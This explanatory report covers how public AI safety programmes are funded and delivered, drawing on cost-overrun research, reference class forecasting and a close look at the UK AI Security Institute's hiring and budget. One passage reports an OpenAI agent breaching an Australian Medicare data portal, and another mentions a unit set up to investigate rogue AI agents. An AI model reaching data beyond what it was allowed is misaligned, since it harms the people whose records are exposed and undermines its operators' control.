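# Why large public AI safety programmes succeed or stall: planning, funding and delivery risks

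## What public AI safety programmes are and how governments pay for them

Public AI safety programmes use government money to test advanced AI systems, research how to make them safe, or supply the computing power this work needs. Nearly all began in 2023 or later, so few have reached the end of their first budget.

The best-known kind of public AI safety programme is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They focus on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises an early comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that the institutes do research, help develop standards and cooperate across borders, but have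 very little regulatory power.

Research funds pay scientists outside the institutes. The UK institute's Alignment Project gives grants for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In July 2025 it had £15.9 million (C$29 million) in backing from funders including a British research agency, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025). Some research money goes to a single team. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister said in September 2026 that the country was investing C$150 million in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

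Public computing means supercomputers that a state builds or buys for researchers. Of these programmes, it is the most like ordinary construction because it needs a site, a power supply and a hardware contract. Testing also depends on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the UK institute, which has priority access to national supercomputers, with the EU AI Office, whose plans for getting computing power remain unclear.

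### The institutes after Bletchley

The UK and the US announced institutes at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of institutes, which now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most of the new bodies are small. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts their average budget at 10 million dollars and their staff at a few dozen.

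Canada moved early to set up an AI safety institute. Its innovation minister raised the idea at Bletchley, and the government budgeted C$50 million for it in April 2024, The Logic reported. The institute opened that November with the C$50 million as its initial budget over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Officials had not yet decided which risks it would test for, or whether it would try to test models before release. The institute has a small office in the innovation department and does its research through two older organisations, the National Research Council and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported that the government pledged another C$50 million in June 2026. On 3 December 2026 the government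 added C$2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Australia took longer. At Seoul in May 2024 it promised to create an institute, but the industry minister, Tim Ayres, did not announce one until November 2025. At the press conference (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres, 2025), he gave no sum and said he expected the institute to be running early in 2026. By the middle of that year it had a head, a research lead on the way and agreements with its UK and Canadian counterparts. In his speech *AI Safety Forum*, the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations.

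The institute's job may soon grow. In November 2026, ministers proposed a dedicated AI safety regulator after the government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. Under the proposal, the institute would carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### From announcement to renewal

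A programme usually passes through five stages: announcement, allocation, hiring or construction, first output and renewal. It can stop at any of them.

Announcing a programme puts a minister's reputation at stake but commits the government to very little else. Eighteen months passed between Australia's promise in Seoul and its announcement of the institute. Even then, the department's plan for building it was still going through the minister's office. A briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) asked Ayres to note the plan by 8 December 2025, about two weeks after the announcement.

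Funding is allocated when it enters an approved budget for specific years. Until then, a programme is easy to cancel because nobody loses money they already have. In 2024, a new UK government cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh whose funding had not been allocated, though the project was later restored.

A government can allocate money to a programme and still never hire anyone for it. Australia's 2024 budget included an AI Advisory Body in a A$21.6 million package. Officials narrowed almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12, but the government scrapped the body fifteen months after announcing it. Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it* reported this from documents that the Senate had forced the government to release. Stopping a supercomputer project at the equivalent stage, procurement and building, costs far more because contractors have already started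 work.

A programme's first output can be hard to date. Canada's institute helped to publish joint model tests in February 2025, three months after it opened, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The institute's web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, carries a first blog post, with guidance for evaluators, from July 2026. Both count as outputs, but the joint tests may reflect the partners' capacity more than the institute's own. Even with staff and money, a programme can produce little at this stage if companies will not let it test their models.

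Programmes need new funding when their first budget runs out. Canada's original money covers five years, so the government will have to decide whether to renew it before the end of the decade. Australia included continuing funding in its first allocation, so the money has no set end date, although any later government can still cut it.

### Announced, allocated and spent

Announced funding is money that a government says it will spend, but it may not be in any budget yet. Allocated funding is in an approved budget for named years. Spent funding has been paid out. Spending usually lags behind allocation because posts take months to fill and grants are paid over several years.

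A programme's multi-year total can be a poor guide to its size in a single year. Australia announced its programme without a figure, and the budget update that followed allocated A$29.8 million over four years from 2025-26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*). The first year's share was A$3.5 million, about 12% of the four-year total (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*). Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, but the research arm at CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). That figure is not the institute's total spending, because it excludes the National Research Council's projects and the institute's own office.

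Comparisons between countries also go wrong when they mix annual and multi-year figures. Dudley-Nicholson's article set Australia's four-year total beside a yearly figure for the UK and a five-year figure for Canada. Australia's institute averages about A$7.5 million a year and Canada's C$10 million, which makes their funding look much more similar.

A government can turn a pledge into an allocation within months. Canada's June 2026 strategy also promised money for a regional programme to help businesses adopt AI. BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge* (2026) reported that the government allocated C$500 million over five years to the programme in October. The strategy's C$50 million for the safety institute counts as announced money until a budget specifies the years in which it will be spent.

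Some plans also rely on co-funding, which is money, goods or services from a source that the main government funder does not control, such as a company, a charity or another state. Co-funding provided as goods or services, such as computing time or free use of a model, is called an in-kind contribution. It can be valuable, but a programme cannot pay salaries with it.

Changes to a big construction project are measured against its baseline, which is the approved cost, schedule and scope. Cost growth is the rise from the baseline cost to the latest estimate or the final cost, with inflation treated the same way in both. Otherwise, a project with an estimate in 2015 prices and a final bill in 2025 prices would show an overrun even if nothing had gone wrong.

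### Multi-year and yearly budgets

The UK government sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can expect to win that vote, so the head of a programme can offer a three-year contract with some confidence. However, the department can move money between its programmes, and a new government can revise all the budgets.

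In the US, a programme normally needs two laws. An authorisation permits it to spend, and an appropriation provides the money, usually for a single fiscal year starting on 1 October. Congress can authorise a large sum for a programme and then appropriate nothing for it. Congress misses the 1 October deadline in most years, and it then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level.

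A continuing resolution is mostly harmless for a settled agency, but it keeps a young programme from growing. Suppose a centre had $10 million last year and plans to spend $30 million this year. Under a continuing resolution, it can spend at a rate of only about $10 million a year, and the law usually forbids new activities. If Congress approves the full $30 million at the end of March, the centre has six months left to use a twelve-month budget. A programme that had no money last year may get none until Congress passes the full-year budget.

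The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) drew the same contrast between the first two institutes. It described the UK body as having a commitment to maintain its yearly funding until 2030, and the US body as having $10 million for 2024/25 and a future that depended on the make-up of Congress. Because the field moves so fast, a long-term budget that looked ample when ministers set it may be too small two years later. For hiring specialists, though, a long commitment is probably more useful than the flexibility to change the budget.

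### Success, stalling and a change of name

A programme succeeds if it achieves its stated purpose close to the planned date and cost, and if decision-makers use the results. How close it must come is a matter of judgement. A supercomputer that opens six months late is still useful for years, but a test report that arrives six months late may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

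How the work will be used is the easiest part to forget. France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Opening an institute is not enough. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability.

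A programme stalls when it still exists but misses its milestones, cuts its output or no longer informs the decisions it was set up to inform. It is cancelled when the government ends it or withdraws its money. It changes purpose when it keeps its staff and budget but does different work, which may go well even though nobody is doing the old work any more. A single case can combine these outcomes. Australia cancelled its Advisory Body and created the institute instead, but it also dropped the mandatory guardrails that the body was meant to help with. A year later, ministers were proposing mandatory protections again.

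A new name does not by itself show that a programme's work has changed. In December 2025 the institutes' network dropped "AI Safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. It kept the same ten members, and in 2026 it finished its first guide to good practice in evaluation. The UK and US institutes also changed their names in 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the British change from "safety" to "security" excluded civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. If so, the concern is the narrower scope, which would matter just as much under the old name.

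### Five questions to ask of any programme

Four causes are the usual suspects when large public programmes fail. AI safety work adds a fifth.

1. Was the timetable realistic? Recruitment, security clearance, procurement and building all take time, and planners can check how long similar projects took.
2. Did the cost grow beyond the baseline, and did the programme shrink or stop because of it?
3. Did the plan depend on other people's money? A partner may pay late, pay in kind or never pay.
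4. Did political priorities change, through an election, a new minister or a new view of what AI policy is for?
5. Can the programme hire the people and get the access to models that it needs?

These questions also need asking of the programmes that succeeded. If a successful institute also had an unrealistic timetable, the timetable is a weaker explanation for a failure elsewhere. The causes can also overlap. For example, a cut after an election may be partly political and partly administrative, if the new ministers chose that programme because nobody had allocated its money.

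The fifth question concerns both pay and access to companies' models. *Regulating AI Agents* found that policy and legal officers at the EU AI Office and the UK institute earn significantly less than counterparts at leading AI companies. Access is harder to secure because a bigger budget does not buy it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model before release, so its access depends on the company's cooperation. Australia's institute works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*.

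Foreign governments can also block access to models. Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models when the US restricted their use to its own nationals, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests*. The regulator that Australia proposed in November 2026 could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which would give the institute's testing a legal basis it now lacks.

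## How often large public projects run late or over budget

Researchers have compared the planned and final costs of thousands of large projects, many of them in IT, transport and energy. Hardly any of them resemble an AI safety institute, but planners can use their record as a starting point for judging a budget or timetable.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and Copenhagen, and his colleagues have built the best-known database of project results. One of those colleagues, Alexander Budzier, now has data on more than 22,000 projects. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that half kept to their budget, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and about 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. In an interview with Mind Tools (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner gave almost the same shares for 16,000 projects, with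 just under half on budget and 8.5% on budget and on time.

The 0.5% figure comes from a strict test, which a project fails whether it opens a month late or ten years late. The size of the overruns is more useful to a planner.

### A few very bad projects

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs across 11,011 projects of 23 types. It divides each project's final cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, when the funder commits to building, with both adjusted for inflation. The table shows eight of the types.

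| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

The average overrun for IT projects is nearly twice that for rail, yet a smaller share of IT projects go badly wrong. The ones that do must therefore have very large overruns.

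In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that firms and US government agencies had finished between 2002 and 2014, including both estimated and final costs for 4,677 of them. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost almost exactly what its planners had expected. The worst overrun was on a small software customisation job, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Because very small projects can produce such extreme ratios, the researchers also split the sample by size, and they found much the same pattern among the large projects. According to *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), almost one digital project in five runs at least 50% over budget, and those projects overrun by 447% on average.

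The IT overruns fit a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted chance of costing more than *x* times the estimate is (2/*x*)^1.3. By this formula, about 41% of these projects cost more than four times their estimate, and 5% more than twenty times. The average overrun is a poor guide to such a distribution because one new extreme overrun can shift it.

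Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that IT cost overruns follow a power law because a problem in one part of a system can set off problems in others. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them independent and a few with many connections. In each of 5,000 runs, they gave one random component an overrun and passed it on to every component that depended on that one. The total overruns followed a power law like the one in the real data. However, the simulation assumed that problems spread at full strength, so it shows that chain reactions could explain the pattern but doesn't establish that they do.

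The IT data also leave out all projects that their owners cancelled. This may be the most serious gap for an AI programme, because cancellation is one of the main ways such programmes fail.

### The UK's major projects

The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) publishes a yearly review of the government's largest and riskiest projects. Its July 2026 report covered 189 projects as they stood at the end of March, with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion (NISTA, 2026). NISTA rated 29 of them green, 109 amber and 34 red, and exempted the other 17 from a published rating.

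These colours are forecasts. Red means a project has serious problems that need urgent attention, and amber means delivery looks feasible but significant issues remain. The official responsible for the project often sets the rating, because NISTA substitutes its own only where it has recently reviewed or supported the work. The 18% of projects rated red is therefore not an overrun rate and is not comparable with Flyvbjerg's figures.

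The list of projects that left the portfolio is closer to a record of results. Of the 42 that left during the year, 26 reported that they had met their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion, and one was replaced. Next year's figures will be hard to compare with these because NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects in April 2026.

### Optimism or deliberate understatement

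Flyvbjerg offers two main explanations for overruns. One is optimism bias, in which planners honestly expect their project to go better than similar ones have. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced this to people planning from the details of their own case and ignoring the record of others. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate the cost because a realistic figure would lose them the approval.

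In an early paper, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated and final costs for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. Final costs exceeded the estimates in 86% of cases and averaged 28% above them across the whole sample. They argued firmly that the cause was deceit. Honest error, they reasoned, would make estimates too high about as often as too low. Estimates would have improved over time if inexperience were the cause, but they found no improvement in 70 years. They rejected optimism on similar grounds, because a whole profession would surely have learned from its mistakes by then. They also drew on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which US transit planners admitted adjusting forecasts to please their superiors. Even so, they did not regard their statistics as final proof of lying.

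Overruns can persist even when estimates are honest, which weakens the argument that planners would have learned from honest mistakes by now. A minister may approve only one or two huge projects and leave office long before either opens, with little chance to learn from the results. Honest estimates can also lead mostly to overruns if governments fund the projects that look cheapest. Suppose ten cities each submit an unbiased estimate for a tram line, some too high and some too low, and the government funds the three with the lowest estimates. Those three will probably overrun, because the lowest estimates are more likely to be too low.

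In the IT results, overruns and underruns were about equally common, which counts against any claim that planners everywhere understate costs. Flyvbjerg's emphasis has also changed. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he gave optimism and misrepresentation as joint causes, but *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, which he wrote with colleagues, identifies behavioural bias as the root cause.

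Comparing planners' private cost estimates with their published ones would give better evidence of whether they misrepresented costs. If engineers privately expected a project to cost £150 million and the ministry announced £100 million, optimism would not explain the difference. Another test is whether underestimates are larger where planners gain more from them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that US states receive most of their highway money by formula, so they gain little from making one road look cheap, while rail schemes often compete for grants. Rail costs exceeded estimates by 45% on average and road costs by 20%, as the misrepresentation theory would predict. But rail is also more complicated to build, and the researchers presented the incentive explanation as speculation.

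For most public programmes, the statistics can show that the first estimate is likely to be too low, but not whether anyone understated it on purpose. The difference still matters to a funder because better forecasting methods help planners who are too optimistic, but a promoter who deliberately understates costs won't want to use them.

### Why long projects are riskier

The longer a project takes to open, the more likely it is that something will disrupt it. An election can bring in a minister who dislikes it, a supplier can fail, or the price of steel or computer chips can jump. If the chance of a serious shock were 10% a year (an invented figure), a two-year project would have a 19% chance of at least one, and a fifteen-year project a 79% chance. The infrastructure projects in NISTA's portfolio last 14.8 years on average.

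Transport projects that take longer tend to have larger cost overruns. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, studied 101 projects that took less than 13 years from the decision to build until opening. Each extra year was associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun, or 3.28 points after adjusting for world region. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found a similar increase of 3.74 points a year in 78 Dutch projects.

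These slopes cannot reliably predict the overrun on a single project, because duration accounted for only about 12% of the variation in overruns in the study of 101 projects. The study also used actual rather than planned durations. Bad ground can make a tunnel both late and expensive, so some of the link between duration and cost does not come from longer exposure to shocks.

Time spent planning before approval can save money, because changing a drawing costs far less than changing a half-finished building. Budzier told the Project Management Institute that most projects spend 3–5% of their cost on planning, while the most successful spend 20–30%. But a long planning stage also gives ministers more time to change their minds before they have allocated any money, as happened in Edinburgh. Starting construction offers some protection, but Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider,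 a giant US particle accelerator, in 1993 after years of rising cost estimates, when tunnelling was already under way.

An AI laboratory that takes six years to build may also open with equipment that its designers chose for models nobody uses any more.

### Reference class forecasting

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) repeats Kahneman's story about a team he joined in Israel to write a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

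The expert had the relevant knowledge but had not used it in his own guess. Reference class forecasting, a three-step method, makes planners use such knowledge. Flyvbjerg produced the first practical forecast of this kind, for transport costs, and planners have since applied the method elsewhere, including to Hong Kong's major roadworks (*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, 2017).

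1. Choose a group of finished projects similar to the planned one. This is the reference class. It needs enough projects to show the spread of results, but adding unsuitable ones makes the forecast worse.
2. Work out how far each project's final cost exceeded its approved estimate, in constant prices, and put the overruns in order.
3. Decide how confident the funder wants to be that the money will suffice. Find the overrun that this share of past projects stayed within, and add it to the new estimate. The addition is called an uplift.

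In an invented example, a government wants to build a laboratory for testing AI systems, and its engineers estimate the cost at £100 million. Planners find 20 comparable projects with these cost overruns, in per cent: −5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 80, 120 and 300.

| Chosen confidence (invented data) | Past projects within this overrun | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
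| 50% | 10 of 20 | 20% | £120 million |
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 50% | £150 million |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 80% | £180 million |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 120% | £220 million |

The engineers' £100 million would have been enough for only three of the 20 projects. A funder who wants 80% confidence needs £150 million, plus an allowance for general inflation. Contractors who know the whole sum is available may find ways to spend it, so the ministry could give the project team £120 million and hold back the other £30 million.

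The average overrun in this class is 42%, but it falls to 28% without the worst project. Because one project can change the average this much, the method uses the whole distribution. Even a budget at 95% confidence would not cover a repeat of the worst case, which would cost £400 million. A sensible funder would deal with that risk by building in stages and deciding in advance when to stop.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, explains that planners can adjust the uplift if they have good reason to think their project is riskier or safer than others in its class. They should do so sparingly, since the method is meant to correct beliefs such as "ours is safer". The report also notes that the method has a major advantage over an ordinary list of risks, because past overruns include the effects of problems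 that nobody had foreseen.

Forecasting from a reference class works only if the people using it want an accurate estimate. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) distinguishes managers who care about accuracy from those who need a low estimate to get their project started. The latter could pick a reference class that produces one, which is a good reason to let the funder or an independent reviewer choose the class.

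### The dispute over measurement

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from, and a large project has many. It has one when ministers approve it, another when the detailed design is ready and another when contractors sign. Peter Love, a researcher in construction management, is a persistent critic of how Flyvbjerg handles this. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that flaws in the method produced the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate time and cost. Love and others prefer to measure from the contract price, because by then the client knows what it is buying. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports Love's view that much of what Flyvbjerg counts as overrun is a change in scope as the project develops.

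The size of an overrun depends on which earlier figure the final cost is compared with. Suppose ministers approve a laboratory at £100 million, then add a secure wing during design. The contract comes to £130 million and the final bill to £143 million. The overrun is 43% of the approved budget but 10% of the contract price.

Flyvbjerg replies that the decision rested on the estimate at approval, so a later figure cannot show whether ministers knew what they were agreeing to. He and his colleagues also suspect that promoters leave out expensive features at first and add them once the project is safe from cancellation. The managers of two Danish links, the Great Belt and the Øresund, disagreed with using the earlier estimate. They asked for *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) to start from a later budget and to exclude design changes that politicians had approved, some of them to protect the environment.

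Both baselines are valid, but they answer different questions. Measuring from approval is better for judging whether a programme will survive politically, because ministers and the press will remember that figure, while measuring from the contract is better for judging how well the managers did. Love's criticism most weakens the claims about what causes overruns. If ministers knowingly added a secure wing, the 43% overrun is not evidence of optimism or deceit.

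Studies also differ in whether they adjust for inflation. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, attribute most of the difference between published averages to this. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* criticises Love's methods in turn, objecting to mixed baselines, mixed price levels and samples that leave out extreme cases. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument because Flyvbjerg's database is not open to everyone.

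### Can underestimating be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that a realistic forecast could do harm. After studying eleven development projects, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. Because of the first mistake, they start projects they would otherwise have refused. Once committed, they find solutions they could not have predicted, and the projects turn out well. He called this the Hiding Hand.

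Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on a much larger sample. They found that projects with unexpectedly high costs usually had smaller benefits than expected too, and that the outcome Hirschman described, in which unexpectedly high benefits outweigh the extra costs, was rare. Hirschman's defenders objected, and Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, conceded that the effect exists but rejected Hirschman's claim that it is typical.

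Flyvbjerg has better evidence than Hirschman on how often large projects miss their forecasts. But his data compare benefits with a forecast, often by counting users in the first year, and a project can fall short of its forecast and still be worth having. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its original estimate, yet few Australians would now want to be without it. But nobody can plan for that kind of luck. A government that wants the discoveries Hirschman described can get them more cheaply by starting with a small pilot.

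### Which class does an AI safety institute belong to?

None of the 23 project types in Flyvbjerg's database fits an AI safety institute. An institute spends most of its money on staff, and staff budgets rarely overrun the way tunnel budgets do. If salaries are higher than planned, the institute hires fewer people. Posts then stay empty, reports are late and models go untested, but the accounts show no overrun. Adding the 73% average overrun for IT projects to an institute's wage bill would therefore be meaningless.

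An AI safety programme's ability to start small should help. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average overrun of 12% for modular projects, which are made of repeated standard parts, such as solar farms, against 54% for the rest. However, they classed as modular the four project types with the lowest overruns in their own table. Their reasons for choosing those types are plausible, but a gap was bound to appear. The 2004 transport study found no support for the related idea that projects overrun less when they can open in sections. Evaluators are also less interchangeable than solar panels, so one missing expert in biological weapons can hold up a whole line of testing.

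Planners of fusion power stations have a similar problem, since nobody has yet built one. They combine several classes of project, including nuclear power stations, big scientific facilities and space missions, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). An AI programme can do the same by splitting its budget. It can compare a new laboratory with other building projects, a custom computing system with IT projects, and its staffing with other new public research bodies, regulators and existing AI safety institutes.

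A forecast for an AI safety institute should cover time and staffing. A planner would want to know how many months similar bodies took to secure funding, what share of their posts they had filled after a year, and when they produced something that a minister or a company used. The institutes' network has only ten members, which is too few for reliable percentages but still useful for comparison. Budzier's main warning sign of a cost blowout is a team that calls its project unique, and another is an unfilled key role. A new AI safety institute is likely to have both.

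## The UK AI Security Institute: quick hiring and a four-year budget

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded AI safety institutes. It has kept working under three prime ministers from two parties, and its published budget runs to March 2030. But in September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without letting the institute test it first.

### From taskforce to institute

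The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 to study the most capable AI models. A New York Times report, which The Indian Express carried in May 2026, traces the institute's origin to a Downing Street meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. At Bletchley in November 2023, Sunak announced that the UK would have a permanent AI Safety Institute.

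Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and now chairs the institute. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. He gave up a large gain by selling, as Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to possibly $900 billion by May 2026. Most of the other leaders also came from outside the civil service. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led a team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

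On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government", but its legal status is quite ordinary. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so ministers could create it without an act of Parliament. It also did not need to build a computing centre before starting work, because it has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

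Backing from the prime minister's office probably mattered most. A new team in a large department has to compete for approvals, office space and exceptions to the usual rules, and officials tend to agree sooner when the request comes from Downing Street. The institute's link to Downing Street grew closer in August 2025, when Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She divided her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

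These arrangements are risky because a minister can close or merge a directorate about as easily as set one up, and because one person held two senior jobs. In September 2026 Leung stepped back from both for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute also changed directors that year. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still interim director in May, and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell held the post jointly. The institute kept publishing test results throughout, so it seems to have enough capable staff below the top jobs to cope with a change of leaders.

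### Why hiring takes longest

By the end of March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). If the taskforce started with almost none in spring 2023, that is a net gain of about three people a month. This is quick for a government body doing such specialised work, but reaching that size still took three years.

Money and computing power can arrive much faster than new staff. A chancellor can announce a budget in an afternoon, and a supercomputer that is already running can take on another user within weeks. A new researcher has to apply, pass interviews, obtain security clearance and serve a notice period. Most of these steps have to happen one after another, so a larger recruitment budget does little to shorten them. New staff then need time to learn how the institute tests models, and the people who run the tests also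 have to train them.

The pool of candidates is also small. People who know how to break the safeguards of frontier models can often earn far more at the companies that make them. The Indian Express reported that the institute pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leaders, and that many of its staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Extra funding does not by itself raise that pay limit. The institute can instead offer public service and the chance to test models from several rival companies, which no single company can match. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

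Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. If a quarter of a 100-person technical team left each year (a hypothetical rate), the institute would need 25 recruits a year to keep the team the same size.

Slow hiring can also reduce a programme's budget. When DSIT published its research budgets in October 2025, it said it would move funds away from programmes that underspend. Unfilled posts can cause underspending, so an institute that hires late could lose some of the money it needs for hiring.

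Competition for staff will probably get worse. The October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Budget also funded a £70 million centre for finding software vulnerabilities and a new AI Biosecurity Lab. All three are likely to want people the institute would also like to hire.

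### The budget year by year

In the June 2025 spending review, the government gave the institute £240 million over four years. DSIT (2025) later divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, compared with £66 million in 2025/26. The government announced another £120 million in October 2026 but did not say which years the money covers. The last two columns of the table are therefore illustrative.

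| Financial year | First plan | If the £120m covers four years | If it covers only the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| Total from 2026/27 | £240m | £360m | £360m |

The first plan cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million in cash terms, a fall of 9%. Over four years, it provided £24 million less than a freeze would have. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the institute's budget that year. An extra £6 million a year would pay for roughly 30 researchers at the top of the pay range, assuming that pensions and other employer costs add 30% to their salaries.

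DSIT described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". That may be right if the 2025/26 figure included one-off costs, but the department did not explain the difference. DSIT's overall research budget, by contrast, was due to grow in real terms over the same period, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, was to receive more cash every year.

The four-year budget makes planning easier, which is why the campaign group CaSE welcomed it in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025). CaSE also pointed out that this was the first multi-year research budget since 2022. For a body that hires slowly, easier planning may be worth more than the £6 million a year the institute lost. The figures are not guaranteed, because DSIT called them a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes and years.

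The £120 million would more than reverse the cut. Again assuming 2% inflation, about £37 million would maintain the institute's 2025/26 spending power until 2030, leaving a little over £80 million for growth. But the money has been announced without named years, so it does not yet count as an allocation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no dates for it, although it spreads £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute over three years. The Budget extracts in Professional Security and the summary by the industry body techUK give no dates either.

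The dates determine whom the institute can hire. If the money covers three years and then stops, the budget could reach £100 million in 2029/30 and fall back to £60 million the following year. Managers would then be wise to spend much of the money on short contracts, grants and computing. A smaller permanent increase would allow them to build a larger team.

The institute's funding is easy to double count. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had £360 million in government funding, which happens to equal the new four-year total. The article appeared five months before the Budget, so its figure cannot include the £120 million and probably covers earlier years.

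### A change of government and a change of name

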